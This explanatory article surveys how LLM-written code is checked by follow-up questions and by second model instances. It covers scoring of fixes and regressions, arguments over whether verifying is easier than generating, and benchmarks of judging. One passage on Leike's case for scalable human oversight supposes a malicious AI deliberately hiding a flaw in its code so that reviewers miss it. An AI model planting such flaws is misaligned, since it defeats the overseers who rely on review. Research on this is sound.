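# Checking LLM-written code and commands with follow-up questions and a second model instance

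## The two practices and how a review is scored

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that produce text in response to requests in ordinary language. People often ask them for code, such as a function, a change to an existing program, or a shell command, which is an instruction typed in a terminal, for example to copy, change or delete files. The code can look right and still be wrong, so many users also check it with an LLM. Some ask the model that wrote the code a follow-up question in the same conversation. Others ask a second instance, of the same model or a different one, to review the code.

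From here on, the *writer* is the model that produced the code or command, and the *draft* is the first version of that code or command. The *reviewer* is whichever model instance examines the draft, even if it is the writer itself.

### Follow-up questions and second instances

A follow-up question is a request about the draft, made in the conversation that produced it. The user might ask the model to explain each line, state what it assumed, or name an input that breaks the code. GitHub, the code-hosting company, advises users of its assistant Copilot to understand suggested code before using it, and suggests asking Copilot Chat to explain it. In its guide to reviewing AI-generated code, GitHub suggests more pointed questions: what the code assumes about the business or its users, which edge cases (unusual inputs, such as an empty list) it might mishandle, and which tests are missing. Rubber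 duck debugging is an older habit of this kind, in which programmers explain their own code aloud to a toy. If the user asks "is this correct?" or "check this and fix any mistakes", the practice becomes same-conversation review, in which the model reviews its own draft with the original conversation still in its context.

OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless", meaning that the model retains nothing between messages. A chat can continue because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. When a user asks about a draft in the same conversation, the model therefore receives the original request, the draft, the rest of the exchange and the question. The context window limits the total number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the input, the answer and any reasoning the model writes before the answer. Anthropic,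 the developer of the Claude models, notes in its guide to the coding tool Claude Code that the window also fills with every file the model reads and every command's output, and that a single debugging session may use tens of thousands of tokens.

An instance is one run of a model on one such context. A new conversation starts a new instance, whose context includes nothing from the old conversation unless a person or program adds it.

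In consumer apps, a new chat may still have some information from earlier ones. Claude's memory feature, which is on by default on the Free, Pro and Max plans, carries details from one chat into the next, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. An incognito chat ignores those memories, but the model can still see the user's profile preferences, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still draw on memories and custom instructions unless the user picks "Unpersonalized" before the first message, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Claude Code loads a file of standing project instructions at the start of every session. These features don't carry over the whole conversation, but a remark from it may reach the new session, so anyone who wants a reviewer with no history should check these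 settings first.

In fresh-instance review, the same model gets the draft in a new conversation, without the conversation that produced it. The user decides what else it sees. In the procedure from Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the user produces a draft in one session, copies only the finished draft into another session with a standard review prompt, then takes the findings back to improve the draft. Song's experiment also includes a reviewer that sees the original prompt as well as the draft, and one that sees the full history. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives reviewers the problem statement and the draft. Anthropic's guide recommends showing a reviewer the changed lines and the criteria they must meet, but not the reasoning behind the change.

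A user can also pass on the whole conversation. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin course slides from September 2026, includes this option in a quiz on which review is the most independent. The choices are a fresh reviewer with read-only access to the change and the code, the writer in the same conversation, a second model that is given the writer's full transcript and asked whether it agrees, and a reviewer that may silently edit anything it finds fault with. The slides favour the fresh read-only reviewer, on the ground that the writer's diagnosis anchors any later check.

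Different-model review also changes the model. GitHub has built it into Copilot's command-line tool, where the main model can send its plan, code or tests to a critic that runs on another company's model. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* argues that such a critic is less likely to share the writer's blind spots. In May 2026 GitHub (2026) extended this to work in both directions, so that a Claude model reviews GPT sessions and a GPT model reviews Claude sessions. Anchoring and shared blind spots are both plausible reasons to prefer one setup over another, but only experiments can show whether they make a measurable difference.

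### An example: splitting a list

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that splits a list into n parts, and the writer returns this:

```python
def split(xs, n):
    size = len(xs) // n
    return [xs[i*size:(i+1)*size] for i in range(n)]
```

Python counts positions from 0. The operator `//` divides and throws away the remainder, and `xs[a:b]` takes the items from position a up to, but not including, position b. With 9 items and 3 parts the function works. With 10 items and 3 parts, `size` is 3, the slices cover positions 0 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 8, and the item at position 9 falls into none of them. The function returns 9 items and no error message. (With 2 items and 3 parts `size` is 0, and the result is three empty lists.)

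A good line-by-line explanation exposes this even to a user who cannot program, because it carries one concrete number through to the end. It might read: "The second line divides the length by n and rounds down, so splitting 10 items into 3 parts gives a size of 3. The third line takes three slices of 3 items each, which makes 9, so the last item is left over."

A wrong explanation can read as well as the good one. For example, the model might say that the second line works out how many items go into each part, and the third line goes through the list and places every item in one of n equal parts. The first claim is true, but the second describes the requested behaviour, which the code doesn't implement. A user who wanted that behaviour will find the explanation reassuring. Adding only that `//` rounds down doesn't help much, because the user still has to work out what the rounding does to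 the tenth item. Asking for an input that breaks the function demands more of the model. If it answers "10 items in 3 parts", the user can run that case and count the parts.

A reviewer given the three lines without the request can trace the same slices and establish that the function loses up to n − 1 items whenever n does not divide the length. But it cannot establish that this is a mistake, because some programs discard leftovers on purpose when a later step needs groups of equal size, and the name `split` does not show which behavior was intended. At most, it can honestly report that this is a bug if the caller expects every item back.

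A reviewer that sees the request can infer that the user probably wants to keep every item, since most people who ask to split a list do. But neither the reviewer nor the writer has enough information to determine whether the user would prefer parts of 4, 3 and 3, parts of 3, 3 and 4, or an error message. If the user said twenty messages earlier that the groups must be equal and the leftovers don't matter, the writer has that instruction in its context, while a reviewer that sees only the code may report a fault where there is none. The drawback of a clean context therefore depends on how much of the user's intention appears only in the conversation.

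### Verdicts, critiques and repairs

A reviewer can return a *verdict*, which is a yes or no or a score for correctness. It can return a *critique*, a written statement of what is wrong and where. Or it can return a *repair*, a new version of the code. For the list function, "incorrect" is a verdict, and "drops the last item when 10 items go into 3 parts" is a critique. One possible repair replaces the body with a single line:

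```python
    return [xs[i*len(xs)//n:(i+1)*len(xs)//n] for i in range(n)]
```

This puts the cuts at 0, 3, 6 and 10, so the parts have 3, 3 and 4 items.

Real setups differ in whether they ask the reviewer for a critique or a finished program. GitHub's critic returns a critique and cannot edit files. In UT Austin's procedure, the reviewer lists faults and only the writer may change the code, accepting each finding or answering it with evidence. The reviewer prompt of Xiang and colleagues instead asks for only a complete final program, either the unchanged draft or an improved version. This makes scoring simple, but a better program does not prove that the reviewer found the fault, because the reviewer may have ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch.

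Most experiments use unit tests to decide whether the code is right. A unit test is a small program that runs the code on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. The original draft would fail a test that splits 10 items into 3 parts and counts what comes back, but it would pass the same test with 9 items. "Correct" in a benchmark therefore means that the code passes the tests written for that benchmark. The reviewer usually sees neither the tests nor their results. Xiang and colleagues also forbid the reviewer to run the code, so it has to judge by reading alone, which is known as static review.

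### Precision, recall, fixes and regressions

Scoring a critique takes two measures. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, and *recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer reports. Say a program has 5 faults and the reviewer lists 8, of which 2 are real. Precision is 2 in 8, or 25%, and recall is 2 in 5, or 40%. The other 6 reports are *false alarms*. Some experimenters combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 31% here.

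A reviewer can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks odd, so high recall alone is weak evidence of a good review. Anthropic warns users in its guide that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound.

Computing recall requires knowing all the faults, so experimenters usually plant them. Song puts five errors into each text or program and matches the reviewer's findings to them by line number, shared keywords and type of error. If the reviewer finds a real fault that nobody planted, this method wrongly counts it as a false alarm.

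Repairs need a different count, one of fixes and regressions. A *fix* turns a failing draft into a passing one, and a *regression* does the reverse. Regressions can easily happen. In the list function, a reviewer that tidies the repaired line by computing the size once, instead of dividing at every cut, brings back the original fault.

Reitich (2026) explains in *Correction and Corruption* why verdicts do not belong in this count. Scoring a repair means checking whether the code passes both before and after it. A verdict doesn't change the code, so scoring it means comparing whether the code is correct with whether the reviewer calls it correct, which gives the reviewer's error rates.

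### The break-even rule

Let a share p of the writer's drafts be correct. Let the reviewer fix a share f of the wrong drafts and break a share r of the right ones. Out of N drafts, (1 − p)N are wrong, so the reviewer makes f(1 − p)N fixes. The other pN are right, so it causes rpN regressions. Subtract, divide by N, and the change in the pass rate is

(1 − p)f − pr.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any set of drafts on which someone has counted all four outcomes. The review helps if f/r is larger than p/(1 − p), or equivalently, if p is below f/(f + r).

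Suppose a hypothetical reviewer fixes half of the wrong drafts and breaks one in ten of the right ones. It reviews 100 drafts from each of two writers.

| | Weak writer | Strong writer |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 60 | 90 |
| Fixes | 20 (half of 40) | 5 (half of 10) |
| Regressions | 6 (a tenth of 60) | 9 (a tenth of 90) |
| Right after review | 74 | 86 |

The reviewer fixes wrong drafts and breaks right ones at the same rates in both columns. It gains 14 drafts for the weak writer but loses 4 for the strong one, because the strong writer produces fewer wrong drafts to fix and more right ones to break. The reviewer breaks even when p, the share of drafts that are right, is 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The ratio of fix rate to break rate needed to break even is p/(1 − p), which rises steeply as p approaches 1. Reitich points out that it is 3 when 75% of the drafts are right and 19 when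 95% are. At 95%, a reviewer that breaks more than one right draft in 19 does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one.

The table assumes that f and r stay the same when the writer changes, but they may well not. The few faults that a strong writer leaves could be the hard ones, in which case f would fall as p rises. Reitich insists that the rates depend on the particular reviewer, prompt, set of tasks and test of success, and are not fixed properties of a model.

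If the reviewer leaves unflagged drafts alone, f is the chance that it flags a wrong draft times the chance that its repair works, and r is the chance that it flags a right draft times the chance that its rewrite spoils the draft. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) breaks the rates down this way for models that correct their own answers without outside help, and *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) does the same for factual claims in chemistry. The reviewer in the table might flag 80% of wrong drafts and repair five in eight of those, while flagging 20% of right drafts and spoiling half of those. Halving its false alarms would lower r to 0.05 and turn the strong writer's loss of 4 drafts per hundred into a gain of half a draft.

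A change in pass rate doesn't show how many correct drafts the review broke. A rise from 70% to 75% could come from 5 fixes and no regressions per hundred drafts, or from 20 fixes and 15 regressions. Published regression rates also use different denominators. Xiang and colleagues divide regressions by all tasks, which gives pr in the symbols above, while Reitich divides by the drafts that were right to begin with, which gives r.

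The general question is whether language models find faults more easily than they avoid making them. Someone with a draft to check needs to know whether, given how often the writing model is right, the reviewer will fix enough wrong drafts to outweigh the correct ones it breaks. The answer may depend on whether the reviewer sees the whole conversation, the request, or only the code, and on whether it is a different model. If the reviewer returns an explanation or critique and a person decides what to do with it, the number of drafts fixed or broken also depends on that person.

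## Theoretical arguments on whether finding faults is easier than writing code

Asking a model to check code makes the most sense if checking is easier than writing, because a model that failed to write a function correctly might still be able to find the fault. Some researchers argue that checking is easier for nearly every kind of task, while others argue that programming is one of the exceptions. They disagree partly because "checking" covers several tasks.

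### The argument that checking is easier

The usual starting point is computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed solution quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, filling in a large Sudoku grid may take a lot of trial and error, but checking a completed one only takes a search for repeated numbers. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

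Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, argues that generative AI's unreliability matters less where checking an answer is far easier than producing one. For example, it is practically impossible to recover two 1000-digit primes from their product alone, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike argues that, as a general principle, evaluating work is easier than producing it. He applies this to formal problems, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. Leike then led OpenAI's alignment team, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend. His case for human oversight of AI relies on the principle, because if judging work is easier than doing it, a person with an AI assistant has an advantage over a similarly capable AI whose work they are judging.

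His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That agreement rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they missed the same mistake.

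To get from Leike's principle to a reason for having a model review code, one has to accept three premises:

1. Judging a result usually takes less work than producing it.
2. Code is not an exception.
3. A model's skills follow the difficulty of the tasks, so a model that can write a certain kind of function can judge such functions at least as well.

Leike himself has doubts about the second. He notes that some things are easy to make and hard to check, such as a signature or an encrypted picture of a dog. He then asks whether evaluating code is still easier than writing it when the evaluator may not run it, and suggests that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He has in mind a malicious AI that hid the flaw on purpose, so the worry is smaller for ordinary mistakes, but static review also has to judge code without running it.

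Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that some code is easier to check than to write and some is not. A team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Following someone else's data-processing program and confirming that it works takes about as long as writing one, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. According to Wei, writing tests that cover enough cases in advance makes any new solution to a coding task quick to check. These examples are illustrations, not measurements, and the Instagram one covers only what a visitor can see. Clicking through the pages can confirm that photos load, but not that private messages are hidden from strangers.

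### The argument that it is not

John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the NP analogy relies on a biased selection of problems. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the analogy shows only that checking a solution is easier than finding one when checking is easy. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write such a program, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts.

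Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do, rather than how their text looks, and that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Meeting a given specification is normally one of these properties, so no general procedure can decide whether programs behave as specified.

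We can give the proof for the list-splitting function from the previous section. Suppose a procedure D could always correctly decide whether a program splits lists properly. For any program A and any input, we could build a new program that first runs A on that input, discards the result, and then splits its own list with correct code. The new program splits lists properly if A halts, but never reaches the splitting code if A runs forever. We could therefore use D to determine whether A halts for every program and input, which Turing proved to be impossible.

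Rice's theorem applies to procedures that must work for every program, but a reviewer only has to judge the one it has been given, which is often easy. In the repaired list function, the first slice begins at 0, each later slice begins where the previous one ends, and the last ends at the length of the list. This proves that every item lands in exactly one part, for any list and any positive number of parts. A checking tool can also avoid the theorem's limit by erring on one side, for example by rejecting every program that it cannot prove correct.

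A commenter under Wentworth's post makes a practical version of the same reply, saying that someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one they can't follow can ask for a plainer one. This works only if the reader can tell that they don't understand the code. The original list function looks fine, and too simple to be worth sending back.

The theorem also doesn't show that the writer has an easier time, since a writer that wants to be certain of its program has to check it too. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), observes that a writer can choose to stay within the part of a subject it understands well, while a checker must deal with whatever it is given. This is plausible for a careful human programmer but less clear for a language model, because nothing forces the model to write only code that it could also analyse. And when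 the same model reviews the draft, it is at least checking the sort of code it would have written itself.

### Showing a fault, showing there is none, and judging intent

One failing input is enough to show that a program has a fault. For the list function, 10 items in 3 parts is such an input. This fits the NP pattern well, because the failing input is a solution that is quick to check. A commenter under Wentworth's post similarly argues that it's very hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but quite easy in practice to verify a correct claim that it has one.

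In the NP analogy, though, the user only has to check a failing input, which is easy, while the reviewer has to find it, which may be hard. The analogy is therefore a good reason to ask a reviewer for a failing input instead of a bare verdict, but it gives little reason to expect that the reviewer will find one.

How hard a fault is to find depends mostly on how many inputs fail. The original function loses items in 73 of the 100 combinations of 1 to 10 items and 1 to 10 parts, so almost any reviewer that tries a few cases will find the fault. If a function fails on one input in a billion, guessing won't find it, and the reviewer has to work from the code. The reviewer still has an advantage, because it needs only one failing input, while the writer's code must be right on every input. This is probably the best argument that finding faults is easier than writing code, but it applies only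 to drafts that have a fault.

If the draft is correct, the reviewer finds no faults and has to decide when to stop looking. Rice's theorem applies to this case. Passing 100 tests does not show that the program would pass the 101st. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) ranks tasks by the quality of the feedback they give a learner. It places program testing among those with one-sided evidence, where wrong candidates eventually fail but nothing ever confirms a right one. Type checking (an automatic check that a program doesn't, say, add a number to a word) and formal proof checking rank one level higher because they always give an immediate and definite answer.

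This suggests asking the writer for a proof along with the program. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it computes a certain function, as one commenter under Wentworth's post notes, but checking a proof that it does is easy. Similarly, in Cook's example, multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of two primes is hard unless whoever made it also supplies the factors. But a proof of correctness needs a precise statement of what the code should do, and Wentworth expects that writing this in a formal language takes at least as much work as writing the code.

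Most reviewers will often be given correct drafts. If the writer is right nine times in ten, then in 90% of reviews the correct answer is that nothing needs changing, which is the answer a reviewer is least able to prove. Arguments about how easy it is to demonstrate faults don't help in those cases.

Judging whether the code does what the user meant is a separate problem. Wentworth gives the example of a buyer who hires a contractor and gets back a big chunk of C code. The buyer has to find out whether it has security holes and whether it does what they want, and they may not understand their own wishes well enough to write them down. He calls such problems "outside of NP". A commenter objects that they aren't computational problems at all, since nobody can state what a correct answer would be. The commenter seems right, so neither the NP analogy nor Rice's theorem has much bearing on intent.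 The same difficulty limits what a failing input can prove, because whether an input fails depends on what the user wanted.

Wentworth's broader complaint does apply to intent. He thinks most things in his house could have been better at little extra cost, but buyers don't know which qualities to look at, so sellers have no reason to improve them. Similarly, a user who has never thought about empty lists won't ask what the function does with one. One commenter replies that a buyer only needs something better than they could have made in the time they had, not the best possible product. That is a reason to use the model's code, but it doesn't help the user notice the flaw.

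### Whether a model can learn anything from reviewing itself

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) raises and then answers a separate objection, which applies whenever the reviewer is the same model as the writer, in the old conversation or a new one. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing data cannot add information about the world that the data lacked. A model that reviews its own draft has only what it learned in training and the text in its context, and the writer had both, so it seems that the review could contain nothing new.

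The reply is that this theorem ignores how much computation it takes to work out what the data implies. The product of Cook's two primes determines both of them, so by this measure the primes contain no further information, but anyone who found them would gain a great deal. The 2026 paper *From Entropy to Epiplexity* generalizes this point. It develops a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data, and argues that computation can create information for such an observer. The objection would also be a reason not to run code, since what the list function returns for 10 items follows from its three lines and the rules of Python, and running it therefore adds no information by the theorem's measure.

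A follow-up question can prompt the model to do work that it skipped the first time. A model can write the three lines of the list function without dividing 10 by 3, but it needs that division to properly answer a user who asks what happens to a list of 10 items. The follow-up makes the same model spend more computation, and on a different question. A second look may add less if the model already reasoned at length about such cases before it first answered.

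Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as drawing out knowledge that a model already has but cannot easily use. Finding the most likely answer under a language model is NP-hard in the worst case, whereas computing the probability it assigns to a given answer is easy. They sampled 50 answers to each problem and kept the one the model rated most likely. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat the ordinary method of taking the most likely next token at each step. However, the model must produce good answers often enough for one to appear in the sample, and the probabilities it assigns must correlate with correctness. Huang and colleagues say that nothing guarantees the second condition in advance. They also tested selection among many answers, which differs from asking a model to criticise one.

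The objection still holds where the model lacks a fact. The model cannot work out whether this user wants the leftover items, however much computation it uses. If it has learned something false about how a library function behaves, it may well rely on that belief both when it writes code and when it reviews it.

### What theory proves about generation with a verifier

*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that some simple-looking tasks are intractable without a process verifier. This is a function that takes the beginning of an answer and returns 1 if some continuation would make it acceptable, and 0 otherwise. In one construction, any algorithm without the verifier needs at least 2^(D − 1) calls to the generator on average to produce an answer of D digits. In another, checking a finished answer is quick but producing one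 is NP-hard.

In their simplest example, the only acceptable answer is a row of D zeros, and the generator picks each digit, 0 or 1, by a fair coin toss. If it can check only finished rows, it needs 2^D rows on average. Each row takes D calls, so the total is D × 2^D calls. With a perfect process verifier, it can toss again as soon as a digit is wrong, which takes an average of two tosses per digit, or 2D calls. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls when checking only finished rows and 40 with the process verifier.

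This argument depends almost entirely on how the verifier is defined. For the list function, a process verifier would have to determine after the line `size = len(xs) // n` whether any way of finishing the function is correct. It should return 1, because a later line could still hand out the leftovers. Always getting this right would require much of the knowledge needed to write the function. A reviewer of finished drafts is closer to the slow method. Suppose its verdicts are perfect and each new attempt is right with the same independent probability p. The user then needs 1/p drafts on average, which is fewer than two when p is 60% but an impractical million when p is one in a million.

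*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the verifier is perfect. The verifier scores how promising a partial answer is. Computing the exact score is typically intractable, so developers train an approximation, and its small errors can add up. In one example, the verifier overrates one of the allowed options by a factor of 1 + ε at every step. After H steps, the error in the distribution of answers grows at least in proportion to ε√H, until it reaches a constant size. An error of 1% per step can therefore distort the distribution substantially over 10,000 steps.

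Rohatgi and colleagues address this by letting the generator erase earlier output. Their procedure adds or removes pieces at random, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the verifier. They prove that, for a broad class of verifier errors, its results do not get worse as the output gets longer. The procedure also outperformed simpler methods in their experiments, which included generating test cases for Python functions.

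Another of their examples is closer to ordinary code review. The verifier's score lags one step behind, so it is the same for every option when the generator chooses, and a generator that only moves forward does no better with the score than without it. One step later, the score reflects whether the last choice was good, so a verifier that is no help in writing can still help in revising. The guarantees hold only if the verifier's errors stay within certain limits, and a reviewer that confidently approves a mistake the writer tends to make may exceed them.

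### From problems to trained models

The remaining premise is that a model is better at tasks that are inherently easier, and none of these arguments supports it. Results about NP and Rice's theorem concern the best possible procedures on the hardest cases. A language model uses the procedures it learned in training, and people mostly ask it for code that is far from the hardest case. A model could be bad at an easy task because it had little training on it.

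Wei's essay helps explain how that might happen. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, checking is fast, many answers can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and it can rank answers by how good they are. Writing code that passes tests meets most of them. So does giving a verdict, because the tests determine whether the verdict was right. A critique is harder to score because, as Zhao notes, a failed test does not show where or why the program failed. Training mainly on test results could therefore produce a model that writes code better than it criticises it, and training on critiques could produce the opposite.

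Leike also treated this as a question for experiment. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he said that nobody really knew yet how well the proposed methods for overseeing AI would work, and that he wanted to build prototypes to find out. The share of wrong drafts that a reviewer fixes and the share of right ones that it breaks also have to be measured, because no theorem gives either number for any model.

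## Benchmarks that compare how well models write and how well they judge

A model's scores for writing code and for judging it are not directly comparable, because guessing scores much higher on judging. Suppose a model writes correct functions for 60% of a set of problems and gives the right verdict on 70% of a set of drafts. If half of the drafts are correct, random verdicts will be right about half the time, whereas random text will almost never be a working function. The score for guessing also depends on how many drafts are correct. If 90% are, a reviewer that approves every draft without reading it scores 90%.

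### Putting both abilities on one scale

One remedy is to subtract the score of the best blind strategy, as *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) does for factual questions. If one proposed answer in ten is wrong, accepting every answer scores 90%, so a model gets credit only for its accuracy above that.

Another remedy is to let the reviewer choose among several drafts and measure how much better the chosen ones are. Both abilities then have the same unit, the share of correct drafts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement the *generation-verification gap*. In slightly simplified notation, it is

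gap(W, R) = J(W[R]) − J(W),

where W is the writer, R is the reviewer and J is the average share of correct drafts. W[R] stands for the writer's drafts weighted by the reviewer's scores. With yes-or-no verdicts, these are simply the drafts that the reviewer approves.

Suppose a writer produces ten drafts for one problem, and six are correct. The reviewer approves five of the six correct drafts and two of the four wrong ones. Five of the seven approved drafts are correct. That is 71%, compared with 60% of all ten drafts, so the gap is about 11 percentage points. A reviewer that tosses a coin keeps about half of each kind, which leaves the share at 60% and the gap at zero. Approving everything also gives a gap of zero.

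More generally, let p be the share of drafts that are correct, a the share of correct drafts that the reviewer approves, and b the share of wrong drafts that it approves. The gap is then

p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b, even slightly. A positive gap therefore shows that the verdicts contain some information about correctness, but not that the model judges better than it writes. The size of the gap is more useful than its sign when deciding whether to ask for a review.

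The size of the gap also depends on the writer. If the same reviewer examines drafts that are 95% correct, the gap falls to about 2 points, because there is little left to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. In the invented example, the relative gap is 29% for the first writer and 39% for the second.

### The first measurements, on summaries

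Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, introduced this way of measuring. At OpenAI, they compared three abilities of the same models:

- The generator score is the average quality of a single answer.
- For the discriminator score, the model writes two answers, estimates how likely each is to contain a flaw, and keeps the one that looks better.
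- For the critique score, the model criticises both answers, a person decides how valid and severe each criticism is, and the answer with the milder one wins.

The difference between the first two scores shows how much the model's verdicts add to its writing, and the difference between the last two shows whether it can explain what those verdicts are based on.

The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, the answer gave a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique corrected this to the video game Minecraft. Human labellers wrote thousands of summaries and critiques, and the researchers trained each model on writing and judging together so that both abilities could draw on the same knowledge. They also used four tasks that a program can score, including adding six-digit numbers.

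Choosing among answers by verdict or by critique beat taking a single answer in almost every case, except where a model could not do the task at all. On summaries, verdicts helped more than critiques, and the gap did not close with larger models. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques. They also mention that the discriminator may have recognised the style of labellers whose summaries tended to be poor.

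Critiques did better than verdicts on addition. The scoring may partly explain this, because the checker discards wrong criticisms but not wrong verdicts, so a model can try out a criticism it has little confidence in.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the critiques help people. Labellers looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques from the model. Some summaries had a flaw that another labeller had deliberately made hard to spot. Labellers found 45% of these flaws with the critiques and 27% without. With the critiques, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, while the share of criticisms that were valid changed little, from 73% to 71%. So the labellers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested. But the task was fairly easy for people, and correctness was judged only by other labellers, who agreed with each other about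 75% of the time when they compared two answers or two critiques.

Asking for critiques was useful, but so was spending the same effort on new drafts. Revising an answer with the best of eight critiques did about as well as writing eight new answers and keeping the best one.

Later work confirmed that these gaps depend on the model and the task. On maths problems, Song and colleagues found that the smallest models had a gap of zero or less, because they could solve some problems but could not recognise correct answers. With some ways of asking for a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used to train the model. When one model reviewed another's answers, stronger reviewers widened the gap, and stronger writers narrowed it because their errors were harder to detect. OpenAI later ran a discriminator test on code with CriticGPT, a model it trained to criticise programs.

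### How the gap varies with the task

A model may not judge better than it writes, even when answers are easy to check. Song and colleagues tested models on 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution only requires looking for repeated numbers. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), solved 9% of them, and selecting answers by its own verdicts raised this to 26%. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2% and gained nothing from its verdicts. They speculate, after seeing the results, that models see plenty of maths checking in training but little Sudoku checking.

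On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point at every model size. Song and colleagues had predicted this because a model either learned the fact or did not, and rechecking the answer adds little.

Davidson and colleagues nevertheless found a large gap between models' ability to recognise facts and their ability to produce them. They distinguish this factual gap from computational ones, such as in Sudoku, and aesthetic ones, such as recognising good prose that one could not have written. They made up 150 facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. When training moved on to other material, the ability to produce the answers faded first.

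Commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the right final score for about half of NBA games from around 2013. When shown a proposed score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. On an even mix of correct and wrong scores, that is 84% accuracy, or 34 of the 50 percentage points available above chance. The model could both recall and judge facts that had plenty of text on the web, and could do neither for facts that had very little, so the gap is limited to facts that a model has partly learned.

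The two studies differ in who supplies the answer. In the trivia test a model chose among answers it had produced itself, so it could never pick a right answer that it had failed to produce, and its wrong answers were ones it presumably already found plausible. In the basketball test, the question contained the right score or a wrong one. A model reviewing its own code is closer to the first case. (The trivia models were also older and had no training in following instructions.)

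Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models began to state the new answers but still approved the old ones too. Something similar could easily happen with code. If a library renames a function, a model might write the new name correctly but still approve a draft that uses the old one. Extra reasoning did not help much in the tests on real facts, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements.

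### Cases where writing outpaces judging

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues argued that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding a person would need to produce it. They compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 language datasets, first at writing an answer and then at picking one from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model beat the workers at writing but lost to them at picking, and on seven, both models did.

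The comparison, though, is between models and people, not between a model's own writing and judging. A model that picked answers very well but slightly worse than people would still count as evidence for the paradox. The models tested are also several generations old. A more lasting result is that GPT-4, when it had to pick the right summary of a text, scored 100% against obviously wrong alternatives but 19% against subtly wrong ones, while people stayed accurate throughout. Any benchmark score for judging therefore depends on how subtle the benchmark's mistakes are.

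Newer results are mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) cites a study of test oracles, the parts of a test that state the expected result, in which models wrote correct oracles more reliably than they recognised them. In the paper's own experiments, however, models were better at judging a proposed solution than at listing all the acceptable ones. Part of the difference probably comes from how much the model has to write, since an oracle can be a single line and a complete list may be long. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that on two collections of exam and maths questions, models checked answers about as accurately as they produced them, with smaller models doing worse at checking.

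*Hard2Verify* (2025) seems to give stronger evidence that models judge better than they write, though the evidence is weak for solutions with many wrong steps. Three leading models wrote solutions to hard maths problems and then marked each of their own steps as right or wrong. They consistently marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. But the two shares have different baselines here too. Marking every step as right would score the same as the share of steps that are right, so a model scores higher at judging whenever it catches more wrong steps than it rejects right ones. If only 20% of the steps in a solution are right, tossing a coin for each step marks about 50% of them correctly.

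### Benchmarks of code judges

Code benchmarks often avoid the problem of the mix of good and bad drafts by presenting drafts in pairs. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) has 5,352 pairs, each with a good and a bad response to the same task, which is writing code, repairing code or writing unit tests. The judge picks the better response, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers tested 26 models. On the code-writing task, every judge in one comparison was substantially less accurate on these pairs than on earlier collections, which contained only a few, relatively simple programming problems. The high scores on those collections were therefore due in large part to easy problems. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) summarizes research on code judges as showing that they come close to human preferences on average, but that their decisions shift with the model, the form of the task and the wording of the prompt.

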